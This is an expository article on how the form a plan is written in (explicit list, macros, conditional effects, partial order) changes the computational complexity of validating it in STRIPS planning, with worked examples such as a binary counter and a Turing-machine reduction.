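# How the form in which a plan is written changes the difficulty of validating it

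## Validating a plan step by step, and how difficulty is measured

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a planner takes a description of the present situation, the available actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Plan validation checks whether an existing plan works, meaning that each action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. The plan may come from a planning program, a language model or a person. Many papers call this task plan verification.

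A plan can be written as a plain list of actions, which is the baseline for comparison, or as a set of nested abbreviations, a rule that picks an action in each situation, a loop or a whole program. These other forms can be far shorter than the list they stand for. Depending on the form, validating a plan can be anything from a quick mechanical check to a problem that no algorithm solves in every case.

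### Planning problems in STRIPS

Most complexity results about planning use a simple formalism named STRIPS, after a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. A STRIPS problem has a finite set of facts that can each be true or false, a finite set of actions, one starting state and a goal.

A state fixes the truth value of every fact. The usual convention is to write it as the set of true facts, with everything unlisted false, so $n$ facts give $2^n$ possible states. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true, or must be false, for the action to be possible) and effects (facts that the action makes true or makes false). The goal is a list of facts that must be true or false at the end; facts outside the list may end up either way. If add(a) is the set of facts that action a makes true and del(a) the set it makes false, then taking a in state s leads to the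 state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_\ell$. It is valid if there are states $s_0, \dots, s_\ell$ such that $s_0$ is the starting state, each $a_i$ is possible in $s_{i-1}$ and leads to $s_i$, and $s_\ell$ satisfies the goal. This is essentially the definition in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2012). There are other versions of STRIPS, some of which forbid negative preconditions, but the common ones can be translated into each other in polynomial time.

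*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives a blocks-world example. Block C sits on block A, and A and B stand on the table. The action that moves C from A to the table requires that nothing is on C and that C is on A. It makes "C is on the table" and "A is clear" true and "C is on A" false. Unlike the definition above, Bylander's definitions allow a plan to contain an action whose preconditions fail, and that action then changes nothing. A validator would reject such a plan. The difference doesn't affect whether a problem has a plan, because deleting the actions that change nothing leaves a plan that is valid under the definition above.

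### The general validation question

Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson define plan validation for any format in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*. Let R be any way of describing action sequences. The input to "plan validation for R" is a planning problem p and a description ρ, in the form R, of an action sequence ω. The question is whether ω is a valid plan for p. If R is the explicit list, ρ and ω are the same. If R is a compact representation, ρ may be much smaller than ω, but the question is still whether ω is valid.

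Bäckström and Jonsson use a stricter version in which ρ can be any string, so the validator must also check that ρ is a proper description of the form R. This is trivial for an explicit list, where the validator only has to confirm that each entry names an existing action, but much harder for a program that is supposed to output the right action for every step number.

### Checking an explicit plan

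The algorithm for an explicit plan follows the definition of validity:

1. Set the current state to the starting state.
2. Take the next action on the list. If the current state violates one of its preconditions, reject the plan.
3. Otherwise remove the facts that the action makes false, add the facts that it makes true, and return to step 2 while any actions remain.
4. When the list is exhausted, accept if the current state satisfies the goal and reject if it does not.

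Validation requires no search, because a STRIPS action has exactly one outcome in a given state, so the list of actions determines every state along the way. Each action has at most $n$ preconditions and $n$ effects, and the goal contains at most $n$ facts, so validating a plan of $\ell$ actions takes at most $2n\ell + n$ operations on single facts, plus the time to look up each action by name. The algorithm stores one state at a time. Conditional effects, which occur only if some fact holds when the action is taken, cause no difficulty, since the algorithm can check the condition in the current state.

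Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, define the execution check recursively, with two cases. An empty list of actions leads from state M to state M′ exactly if M and M′ are the same. A list that begins with the action α leads from M to M′ exactly if M satisfies the precondition of α and the rest of the list leads to M′ from the state that α produces.

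Howey, Long and Fox (2004) developed VAL, the standard tool for validating plans, for the third International Planning Competition, where it validated several thousand of the competitors' plans. It reads problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, whose core is STRIPS. VAL also accepts actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, which make validation more complicated. For example, to confirm that a battery never drops below its minimum charge during an action, VAL may have to find the roots of a non-linear function.

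VAL is still in everyday use. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used it in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* to check every plan their language models produced, and discarded those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks with plans that passed, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. One valid plan from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps, which would be tedious to check by hand but is a small input for the algorithm above.

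It is less clear whether a language model could also do the checking. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied whether transformers, the networks behind these models, can learn to validate long plans from short examples. They proved that this is possible for planning domains in which every listed effect changes a fact. In such a domain, one can tell whether a fact is true by counting how often the plan makes it true and how often false. In unrestricted STRIPS, an action may "add" a fact that already holds, so counting can give the wrong answer and one must find the last action that added or deleted the fact. Sarrof and colleagues constructed STRIPS domains of this kind for which their theory predicts that transformers will not generalise to longer plans, although a short conventional program can do the check easily.

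Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, argue that a validator makes a plan more trustworthy mainly because it should be simpler than the planner, and so easier to inspect. The validator VAL only partly meets this standard. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that it accepted some wrong plans and crashed on some correct ones. By their rough count, the code that decides whether a plan is valid takes 224 lines in VAL, while their formal specification takes 50. They also gave a machine-checked proof that their own optimised validator agrees with that specification.

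Validity is also relative to the problem as written. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from the Planetarium benchmark in which language models wrote PDDL that was mostly well-formed but had the intended meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time. A validator cannot detect that a plan reaches the wrong goal if that goal is the one in the file.

### Problems stated with action schemas

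PDDL files usually describe actions with schemas, which are templates with variables, such as "move block x from y to z", instead of listing each action. In Bylander's encoding of the blocks world, $b$ blocks require $b^3 - b^2$ separate actions, or 990,000 for 100 blocks, but a few schemas cover them all. With $m$ objects, a schema with $k$ variables stands for up to $m^k$ actions, so writing out every action can make a problem exponentially larger.

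A validator never has to write out all the actions that the schemas generate. Each entry in the plan names its objects, as in "move C from A to the table", so the validator substitutes them for the schema's variables to get the one action it needs, then continues as before. Lin, Olz and colleagues point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* that validating explicit plans therefore remains polynomial for problems with schemas.

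The polynomial result assumes that preconditions are plain lists of facts. Some planning languages also permit formulas with "for all" and "there exists". *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) states that if these can nest without limit, just deciding whether a single state satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete (explained below), but that the nesting is shallow in practice. The polynomial result also depends on what counts as a valid plan. In hierarchical task network planning, a plan must reach the goal and also arise from breaking down given tasks by prescribed methods. Lin and colleagues show that checking an explicit action list against that requirement is NP-complete, even without schemas.

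### The complexity classes

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by the worst-case time or memory an algorithm needs to answer them, as a function of the input size $n$. Polynomial time or memory is bounded by a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. An exponential function such as $2^n$ eventually outgrows every polynomial.

A question is *hard* for a class if every question in the class translates into it in polynomial time. A hard question that also belongs to the class is *complete* for it. Complete questions are the most difficult in their class, because a fast algorithm for one would yield a fast algorithm for every question in the class.

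P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. Validation of explicit plans is one of them.

NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that one can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete example is whether a planning problem has a plan of at most $k$ steps, where the input gives $k$ as a row of $k$ tally marks. The evidence is the plan itself, which is short because it has no more steps than there are marks, and the algorithm above checks it.

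For problems in coNP, the "no" answers have short evidence. One example is deciding whether a valid plan is as short as possible. A shorter valid plan proves that the answer is "no", but no comparably short proof of a "yes" answer is known. Lin and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete.

Pi-2-p contains questions of the form "for every x there is a y such that a quick check succeeds". NP and coNP both lie within it. An example is validating a plan given as a short procedure for looking up any chosen step. For every step that destroys a fact, and every later step that needs the fact, there must be a step in between that restores it. Bäckström and colleagues prove that this problem is Pi-2-p-complete. Longer alternations of "for every" and "there is" give further classes, which together make up the polynomial hierarchy. If two neighbouring levels were equal, all the levels above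 would equal them too, and the hierarchy would collapse. Most complexity theorists think this does not happen, so proving that a claim implies a collapse counts as strong evidence against the claim.

PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can decide with polynomial memory and no limit on time, including the whole polynomial hierarchy. The standard planning example is plan existence, the question of whether a STRIPS problem has any plan. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Helmert and Röger (2025) record in *Planning and Optimization B7. Computational Complexity of Planning* that plan existence is EXPSPACE-complete when the problem comes with action schemas. Undecidable questions lie outside all these classes, since no algorithm can answer every case correctly in finite time. Plan existence becomes undecidable in most variants of planning with numerical variables.

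### Why finding a plan is harder

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can solve it with polynomial memory, though the running time is enormous. If a plan passes through the same state twice, the steps between the two visits can be removed and the plan remains valid. With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ states, so a solvable problem always has a plan of fewer than $2^n$ steps. An algorithm can check whether state T is reachable from state S in at most N steps by trying every state as a midpoint and checking both halves recursively, each with a limit of N/2. The recursion is about $n$ levels deep, and each level stores only a few states.

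For the other half of the proof, Bylander translates an arbitrary computation with polynomial memory into a planning problem. The computation runs on a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape. Facts in the planning problem record the symbol in each tape cell, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. Three actions reproduce each transition, and the goal is for the machine to accept its input. The problem then has a plan exactly when the machine accepts.

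None of these actions needs more than two preconditions and two effects, so the difficulty does not come from complicated actions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each action has one precondition and one effect. Deciding whether a plan exists is known to be NP-hard in that case, but whether the problem is in NP is still open. Plan existence drops to NP-complete if actions can never make a fact false, because a shortest plan then has no more steps than there are facts. Validating an explicit plan takes polynomial time in all of these cases.

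Being able to check a plan with a polynomial algorithm is not enough to place plan existence in NP. NP requires evidence whose size is polynomial in the size of the problem, and some planning problems have only plans that are much longer than that.

### The binary counter

The simplest such problem makes a planner count. In the construction of Bäckström and Jonsson, the facts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ serve as the digits of a binary number, with $x_1$ the lowest digit, true meaning 1 and false meaning 0. Action $a_i$ requires that $x_i$ is false and that all lower digits are true; it makes $x_i$ true and all lower digits false. This is the ordinary rule for adding one with carrying. With three digits the actions are:

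| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | $x_1$ false | $x_1$ true |
| $a_2$ | $x_2$ false, $x_1$ true | $x_2$ true, $x_1$ false |
| $a_3$ | $x_3$ false, $x_2$ and $x_1$ true | $x_3$ true, $x_2$ and $x_1$ false |

All digits start out false, and the goal is that all are true, so the task is to count from 0 to 7. The plan is $a_1, a_2, a_1, a_3, a_1, a_2, a_1$. A validator processes it as follows, with states written in the order $x_3 x_2 x_1$:

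| Step | Action | State before | Preconditions hold? | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1$ | 000 | yes | 001 |
| 2 | $a_2$ | 001 | yes | 010 |
| 3 | $a_1$ | 010 | yes | 011 |
| 4 | $a_3$ | 011 | yes | 100 |
| 5 | $a_1$ | 100 | yes | 101 |
| 6 | $a_2$ | 101 | yes | 110 |
| 7 | $a_1$ | 110 | yes | 111 |

The final state satisfies the goal, so the validator accepts the plan. It has tested 11 preconditions, made 11 changes and compared 3 facts with the goal. That is 25 operations, below the general bound of $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 7 + 3 = 45$. If the fourth action had been $a_2$, the validator would have stopped there, because $a_2$ needs $x_2$ to be false and $x_2$ is true in state 011.

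In every state of the counter except the last, only the action for the lowest false digit is possible, and it raises the number by one. The only plan for $n$ digits therefore has $2^n - 1$ steps and visits every state. By the loop argument, a shortest plan for a STRIPS problem with $n$ facts can never be longer than this, so the counter is a worst case for plan length.

The problem stays small even when the plan is very long. With $n$ digits, its actions contain $n(n+1)$ preconditions and effects in total, which is 12 for three digits. For 30 digits the total is 930, and the plan has 1,073,741,823 steps. For 100 digits the total is 10,100, and the plan has about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ steps, too many to write out.

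### Size of the input

A validator receives both the problem and the plan, so Bäckström and colleagues measure its running time against their combined size in bits, $\|p\| + \|\rho\|$. For the counter's explicit plan, the algorithm performs at most $2n(2^n - 1) + n$ operations. This bound is exponential in $n$ but polynomial in the input size, because the input includes a list of $2^n - 1$ actions and validation takes only modestly more work than reading the input.

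Now suppose the same sequence is written in a shorter form, such as a macro plan, which needs only about $n$ short definitions. A validator that expands the plan and walks through its steps does the same work as with the explicit list, but that work is exponential in the size of the much smaller input. To run in polynomial time, a validator for the shorter form has to decide whether the plan is valid without visiting the steps one at a time, and whether it can do so depends on the form.

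The way a number is written has the same effect. Lin and colleagues give the example of 5, which is 11111 in tally marks and 101 in binary. Deciding whether a problem has a plan of at most $k$ steps is NP-complete if $k$ is written in tally marks and PSPACE-complete if it is written in binary. The counter shows why. In binary, $k = 2^n - 1$ takes only $n$ digits. No shortest plan exceeds this limit, so the question becomes whether any plan exists, and the plan that would serve as evidence may be exponentially longer than the input. In tally marks, the same limit takes $2^n - 1$ symbols, so a plan of that length is again short relative to the input.

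## Plans compressed with macros

A macro is a name for a sequence of actions. In a macro plan, the sequence may also contain the names of other macros, but no macro may contain itself, directly or through others. One macro, the root, stands for the whole plan. Replacing each name with its definition until only actions remain gives exactly one explicit plan.

Planners have used macros almost since the field began, mostly to speed up search, because a stored sequence can serve as one large action. Bäckström and Jonsson treat macros as a form of compression. They point out that a macro plan is a context-free grammar, the kind of rule system that defines the syntax of programming languages. The actions are the symbols of the final string, the macros are variables, and each macro's definition is a rule for rewriting it. Each macro has only one rule and never reappears in its own expansion, so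 the grammar generates a single string, whereas most grammars generate many. Computer scientists use such grammars to compress text and have algorithms that search the compressed text without unpacking it. A validator for macro plans similarly needs a way to check a plan without expanding it.

### The counter as a macro plan

In the binary counter, action $a_i$ sets digit $i$ to 1 and all lower digits to 0. To count as far as possible with $i$ digits, one first counts through the lower $i-1$ digits until they are all 1. Then $a_i$ resets them to 0, and one counts through them again. As macros, this is

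$$M_1 = a_1, \qquad M_i = M_{i-1},\ a_i,\ M_{i-1} \quad (i \ge 2),$$

with $M_n$ as the root. $M_3$ expands to $a_1, a_2, a_1, a_3, a_1, a_2, a_1$, the seven-step plan for three digits.

Let $L_i$ be the number of actions in the expansion of $M_i$. Then $L_1 = 1$ and $L_i = 2L_{i-1} + 1$. Adding 1 to both sides gives $L_i + 1 = 2(L_{i-1} + 1)$, and since $L_1 + 1 = 2$, $L_i = 2^i - 1$. For $n = 100$, the expanded plan has about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ actions. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. The macro plan consists of 100 definitions, with a total of 298 symbols on their right-hand sides.

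Storing one number for each macro, and working upwards from the smallest, was enough to find the length without expanding the plan. Validation can work the same way if we replace each macro's length with a short description of what must be true before it runs and what it changes.

### Combined preconditions and effects

A literal is either $x$, meaning that fact $x$ is true, or $\neg x$, meaning that it is false. For an action $a$, let pre(a) be the set of literals it requires and eff(a) the set it brings about. A set of literals is consistent if it doesn't contain both $x$ and $\neg x$ for any fact $x$. For two sets $E$ and $F$, let $E \ltimes F$ be the set obtained by removing from $E$ every literal that $F$ contradicts, then adding $F$. A state $s$ is a complete list of literals, one for each fact, and taking $a$ in $s$ leads to $s \ltimes \mathrm{eff}(a)$.

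Bäckström and colleagues define the preconditions and effects of a whole sequence by adding one action at a time. The empty sequence has no preconditions and no effects. If the action $a$ follows the sequence $\omega$, then

$$\mathrm{pre}(\omega; a) = \mathrm{pre}(\omega) \cup (\mathrm{pre}(a) \setminus \mathrm{eff}(\omega)),$$

$$\mathrm{eff}(\omega; a) = \mathrm{eff}(\omega) \ltimes \mathrm{eff}(a).$$

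The longer sequence needs everything that $\omega$ needs, plus whatever $a$ needs and $\omega$ does not supply. Where their effects disagree, the effect of $a$ overrides that of $\omega$. The longer sequence must also be consistent, meaning that $\omega$ is consistent and $\mathrm{eff}(\omega) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a)$ contains no contradiction. If there is a contradiction, $\omega$ leaves some fact with the opposite value from the one $a$ needs, so the longer sequence cannot be executed from any starting state.

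These three pieces of information about the sequence are sufficient for validation. Bäckström and colleagues state that $\omega$ leads from state $s$ to state $t$ if and only if $\omega$ is consistent, $\mathrm{pre}(\omega) \subseteq s$ and $t = s \ltimes \mathrm{eff}(\omega)$.

Since the parts of a macro can themselves be macros, a validator has to join whole sequences. The same rules work with a sequence $\beta$ in place of the single action:

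$$\mathrm{pre}(\alpha; \beta) = \mathrm{pre}(\alpha) \cup (\mathrm{pre}(\beta) \setminus \mathrm{eff}(\alpha)), \qquad \mathrm{eff}(\alpha; \beta) = \mathrm{eff}(\alpha) \ltimes \mathrm{eff}(\beta).$$

To see why, suppose that the summaries of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are correct and that $\alpha$ leads from $s$ to $t$. A literal that $\beta$ needs holds in $t$ exactly when either $\alpha$ made it true or it held in $s$ and $\alpha$ did not reverse it. So all the preconditions of $\beta$ hold in $t$ exactly when $\alpha$ reverses none of them and $s$ already contains the ones that $\alpha$ does not supply. The consistency check tests for reversals, and the rule for pre(α; β) collects the literals that $s$ has to contain. The final state is $s$ overwritten first by eff(α) and then by eff(β), which equals $s \ltimes (\mathrm{eff}(\alpha) \ltimes \mathrm{eff}(\beta))$.

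The consistency check does not catch one kind of conflict. If $\alpha$ requires $x$ and does not change it, while $\beta$ requires $\neg x$, the combined preconditions contain both $x$ and $\neg x$. No state satisfies them, so a validator can reject the plan at that point.

The algorithm for a macro plan is as follows:

1. Delete any macros that the root does not use. Arrange the rest so that each one comes after all the macros in its definition. This is always possible, because no macro contains itself.
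2. For each macro in turn, join the summaries of its parts from left to right. Reject the plan if a join produces a contradiction.
3. Accept if the starting state $I$ satisfies pre(root) and the state $I \ltimes \mathrm{eff}(\text{root})$ satisfies the goal. Otherwise reject.

With $n$ facts, a summary contains at most $n$ preconditions and $n$ effects, however long the sequence it summarizes. Each join therefore takes a number of operations proportional to $n$. There are fewer joins than symbols in the definitions, so if the definitions contain $m$ symbols, the running time is roughly proportional to $mn$. This is polynomial in the size of the problem and the macro plan and does not depend on the length of the explicit plan, so validating macro plans is in P. Validating the plan for the 100-digit counter takes 198 joins.

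### Validating the three-digit counter

The table gives the summary after each join.

| Sequence | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| $M_1 = a_1$ | $\neg x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $M_1, a_2$ | $\neg x_1, \neg x_2$ | $\neg x_1, x_2$ |
| $M_2 = M_1, a_2, M_1$ | $\neg x_1, \neg x_2$ | $x_1, x_2$ |
| $M_2, a_3$ | $\neg x_1, \neg x_2, \neg x_3$ | $\neg x_1, \neg x_2, x_3$ |
| $M_3 = M_2, a_3, M_2$ | $\neg x_1, \neg x_2, \neg x_3$ | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |

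In the second row, $a_2$ requires $x_1$ and $\neg x_2$. $M_1$ supplies $x_1$, so only $\neg x_2$ is added to the preconditions. Then $a_2$ makes $x_1$ false again, overwriting the effect of $M_1$. In the third row, the second copy of $M_1$ requires $\neg x_1$, which $a_2$ has just supplied, so it adds no precondition. The last two rows follow the same pattern one digit higher.

$M_3$ requires all three digits to be 0 and leaves all three at 1. These conditions match the starting state and the goal, so the plan is valid. The same argument applies from $M_{i-1}$ to $M_i$ for every $i$, so $M_n$ counts from 0 to $2^n - 1$ for any number of digits $n$.

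Now suppose the definition of $M_3$ had $a_2$ in the middle instead of $a_3$. $M_2$ leaves $x_2$ true, but $a_2$ needs it to be false, so the first join would fail. The failure also shows where the mistake is, since it occurs in one definition and involves one fact.

### Long plans that planners can find quickly

Giménez and Jonsson (2008), in *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs*, ask whether problems with exponentially long plans are hard in themselves or only because the plans take so long to write down. They compare two artificial tasks that both start from a logical formula with $k$ clauses. The first is to print $2^k$ copies of the symbol 1. The second is to print $2^k$ copies of 1 if some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, and $2^k$ copies of 0 if none does. Both take exponential time because the output is exponentially long. If a program may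 abbreviate the output, for example as "$2^k$ copies of 1", the first task becomes trivial, but the second still involves solving an NP-complete problem.

Giménez and Jonsson show that a class of planning problems named 3S is like the printing of ones. The definition uses the causal graph, which has an arrow from fact u to fact v if some action that changes v also requires or changes u. In 3S this graph has no cycles, which implies that each action changes only one fact. Every fact must also be of one of these types:

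- A static fact cannot change or never needs to.
- For a symmetrically reversible fact, each action that switches it has a counterpart that switches it back under the same other conditions.
- A splitting fact divides the graph, so that the part that depends on its being true is separate from the part that depends on its being false. A plan never has to change such a fact more than twice.

One example in the class has facts $v_1, \dots, v_n$, all false at the start, and the goal is that $v_n$ is true and the others are false. Switching $v_i$ on or off requires $v_{i-1}$ to be true and all the facts before $v_{i-1}$ to be false. To change $v_3$, one must first switch $v_1$ on, then $v_2$ on, then $v_1$ off. Afterwards, one must switch $v_2$ off again, which also requires switching $v_1$ on and then off. The shortest plan has $2^n - 1$ steps.

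The algorithm of Giménez and Jonsson goes through the facts in the order of the causal graph and builds at most two macros for each, one to switch it on and one to switch it off. A macro may change other facts, but it restores them before it ends. In the example, "switch $v_i$ on" consists of the macro that switches $v_{i-1}$ on, the single action that changes $v_i$, and the macro that switches $v_{i-1}$ off. No macro has more than three elements. With $|A|$ actions and $|V|$ facts, the running time is at most proportional to $|A||V|^2$. The algorithm finds a plan whenever one exists.

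The plan can be much longer than necessary. Giménez and Jonsson describe a variant of the example that can be solved in $n$ steps, but their algorithm may produce a plan with $(3^n - 1)/2$ steps. With 20 facts, this is 1,743,392,200 steps instead of 20. A validator would rightly accept that plan, since a plan's validity doesn't depend on its length. Finding a shortest plan for problems in 3S is NP-hard.

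*The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (Jonsson, 2009) describes an algorithm that finds shortest plans for problems whose causal graph reduces to a tree with all arrows pointing towards the root. The algorithm can take exponential time in general, but it takes polynomial time for several subclasses of these problems. In one subclass, each action that changes a variable specifies the values of all the variables that can directly or indirectly influence that variable.

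The Tower of Hanoi belongs to this subclass. Moving disc $i$ from peg A to peg B requires every smaller disc to be on peg C. For each $i$, the algorithm stores at most nine macros, one for each choice of starting and final peg, that carry the $i$ smallest discs from one peg to the other. Three of these are empty because the two pegs are the same. To carry $i$ discs from A to B, the macro carries $i-1$ discs from A to C, moves disc $i$ to B, and carries the smaller discs from C to B. With 64 discs, at most 576 macros describe a plan of $2^{64} - 1$ moves, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. The variables have three values, one for each peg, but the rules for joining summaries still work, with entries such as "disc 3 is on peg B" in place of literals.

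A planner that builds macros for each subgoal separately can produce macros that don't combine into a valid plan. In Jonsson's example, a variable $v_1$ starts at 0 and can change once, either to 1 or to 2. One goal requires it to be 1 at some point, and the other requires it to be 2. Each goal has a working macro, but no plan achieves both. Joining the two macros' summaries exposes the conflict, because whichever macro comes first leaves $v_1$ at 1 or 2, and the other needs it to be 0.

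Macros do not make every problem with long plans easy to solve. Giménez and Jonsson also studied problems whose variables each have many possible values and form a chain, where every action depends only on the variable it changes and the one before it. For some of these problems, even the shortest plan is exponentially long. Deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard for this class, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve all of these problems, whether it writes the plans with macros or in any other format.

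Macro plans can be validated in polynomial time, so one of polynomial size is an NP certificate that the planning problem is solvable. Bäckström and colleagues note that the planning problems with macro plans of polynomial size therefore form a class within NP, whereas deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, some solvable problems have no macro plan of polynomial size.

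### Conditional effects

So far, every action has had the same effects in every state where it is possible. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2000) defines actions whose effects have the form "if these facts hold, then those facts become true or false". The conditions refer to the state just before the action, and all effects whose conditions hold occur at once. In one of Nebel's examples, the action is running the typesetting program LaTeX, which requires a source file and always produces an output file. The citations in the output become correct if a bibliography file is present and incorrect if it is missing.

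A validator that steps through an explicit plan can test conditions in the current state, but a macro's summary has to cover every state in which the macro might start.

The summary can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Let action $f_i$ flip the fact $y$ if $x_i$ is true and do nothing otherwise. After $f_1, \dots, f_n$, the value of $y$ has changed exactly if an odd number of the facts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are true. Suppose we write the whole sequence as a single action with conditional effects, where each condition is a list of literals. Every combination with an odd number of true $x_i$ then needs its own condition, once for $y$ true and once for $y$ false, because a condition that left out one of the $x_i$ would also cover cases with an even number. The single action therefore needs $2^n$ conditional effects, which is more than a billion for $n = 30$, while the original actions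 have two each.

This example has another short description, "$y$ flips if an odd number of the $x_i$ are true", so it doesn't prove that validation is hard. The following derivation proves this by using macros to run an arbitrary computation.

### A macro plan that runs a Turing machine

The claim is that validating macro plans is PSPACE-complete if actions may have conditional effects. To show that it is PSPACE-hard, take any decision problem in PSPACE and a deterministic Turing machine that solves it using at most $p$ tape cells, where $p$ is polynomial in the length of the input. As in Bylander's encoding, the planning problem has one fact for each symbol that each cell can contain, one for each position of the head and one for each state of the machine. The starting state describes the machine before its first move on the given input. The goal is for the machine to be in its accepting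 state.

There is only one action, *step*, and it has no preconditions. For each cell, each symbol and each machine state in which the machine is still running, *step* has a group of conditional effects that carry out the machine's rule for that case. Suppose the rule for state $q$ and symbol 0 is to write 1, move right and enter state $r$. For cell 5, *step* then contains the following:

- Condition: the head is at cell 5, the machine is in state $q$, and cell 5 contains 0.
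- Effects: cell 5 contains 1 and no longer 0, the head is at cell 6 and no longer at cell 5, and the machine is in state $r$ and no longer in $q$.

If a rule leaves something unchanged, such as the symbol, the corresponding effects are absent. While the machine is running, exactly one of the conditions holds, so *step* performs one move. Once the machine has halted, no condition holds and *step* changes nothing.

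The macros repeat this action:

$$D_0 = \textit{step}, \qquad D_i = D_{i-1},\ D_{i-1} \quad (i \ge 1).$$

$D_k$ stands for $2^k$ moves. To choose $k$, count the situations the machine can be in. With $Q$ machine states and $C$ symbols, there are at most $Q \cdot p \cdot C^p$ combinations of machine state, head position and tape contents. A deterministic machine that returns to an earlier situation will repeat itself forever. If it accepts at all, it therefore does so in fewer moves than there are situations. It is enough to let

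$$k = \lceil \log_2 Q + \log_2 p + p \log_2 C \rceil,$$

which is polynomial in the length of the input. The extra moves do no harm, because *step* leaves a halted machine alone. $D_k$ is therefore a valid plan exactly if the machine accepts its input.

For example, a machine with 10 states (two of them halting), 3 symbols and 100 tape cells gives a planning problem with 410 facts, and *step* has 2,400 conditions. The formula gives $k = 169$, so 169 short definitions on top of *step* stand for about $7.5 \times 10^{50}$ moves. The description takes polynomial time to write, so a polynomial algorithm for validating these plans would solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

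Polynomial memory is enough for validation, because a validator can walk through the explicit plan without writing it out. It stores the current state and a stack that records its position in each macro it has begun but not finished. When it reaches the name of a macro, it moves to that macro's definition, and at the end of the definition it returns to where it left off. No macro contains itself, so the stack never holds more entries than there are definitions. The validator checks the preconditions of each action and updates the state, then checks the goal at the end of the plan. This may take exponential time, but only polynomial memory. Giménez and Jonsson suggest the same kind of stack for executing macro plans. Validation is therefore in PSPACE, and since it is also PSPACE-hard, it is PSPACE-complete.

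The planner has no choices in this construction because there is only one action, and it is always possible. The only question is what the state will be after a very long run.

Bylander's encoding of a Turing machine in plain STRIPS does not cause the same difficulty. A machine that accepts after $t$ moves gives a plan with $3t + 1$ steps, each of which specifies the rule and the tape cell involved. The plan is a record of the computation, so whoever writes it must already have run the machine. A macro can shorten this record only where the machine repeats the same moves on the same cells. With *step*, the plan is the same for every input, so the validator has to work out the record itself.

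Nebel shows that conditional effects cannot in general be translated into ordinary actions if plans may grow only by a constant factor, though they can if plans may grow polynomially. Even then, the translation does not preserve the macros. A given sequence of ordinary actions has the same effects wherever it can be executed, while *step* has different effects in different states. Different occurrences of *step* must therefore become different sequences, so $D_{i-1}, D_{i-1}$ no longer repeats the same sequence twice.

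The treatment of failed actions matters for the same reason. Under Bylander's convention, an action whose preconditions fail changes nothing, so every precondition acts as the condition of a conditional effect. A macro that lists 2,400 ordinary actions, one for each condition in the example above, can therefore replace *step*. Whenever the machine is running, exactly one of these actions has its preconditions met, so each pass through the list performs one or more moves, all of them correct. As before, doubling the list $k$ times runs the machine to the end. Validating macro plans is thus PSPACE-complete under Bylander's convention, even in plain STRIPS, but takes polynomial time under the usual convention, which rejects a plan with a failed action.

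PSPACE-completeness concerns the worst case, and a problem with few facts is still manageable. For each macro, a validator can store a table of the final state for every possible starting state, and combine two macros by looking up the first one's results in the second one's table. With 20 facts, each table has 1,048,576 entries, and the time no longer depends on the length of the explicit plan. With the 410 facts of the example machine, each would have $2^{410}$ entries. When effects are fixed, the summary of a sequence stays small because it has at most one precondition and one effect per fact. When effects depend on the state, the summary may have to distinguish among exponentially many starting states, and if P and PSPACE differ, no method can always replace it with something short that is quick to compute and use.

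### Partially ordered plans

A partially ordered plan consists of a set of actions and constraints of the form "A comes before B". Actions without a constraint between them may occur in either order. Such a plan compactly describes many explicit plans, and it is valid only if every permitted order works. Twenty actions with no constraints have $20!$ orders, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, so a validator cannot try them one by one.

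With fixed effects, it doesn't have to. Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, give a test that looks at each action e and each fact p that e needs to be true. The test has three requirements:

1. Either p is true at the start, or some action that must come before e makes it true.
2. No other action that could come either before or after e makes p false.
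3. If an action that must come before e makes p false, then some action that must come between the two makes p true again.

To include the goal, one adds a final action whose preconditions are the goal facts. The plan is valid if and only if every precondition of every action passes. With $\ell$ actions and $n$ facts, the test takes at most about $\ell^3 n$ comparisons.

One of their examples has five actions. If we read the fact r as "the bench is clean", actions A and C each make the bench dirty, B and D each clean it, and E needs it to be clean. A must come before B, C before D, and all four before E. The first four actions can occur in six orders, and in some, C dirties the bench after B cleans it. The plan is still valid because every action that dirties the bench has its own cleaning action between it and E. An earlier approximate method by Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy does not establish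 that the bench is always clean when E starts.

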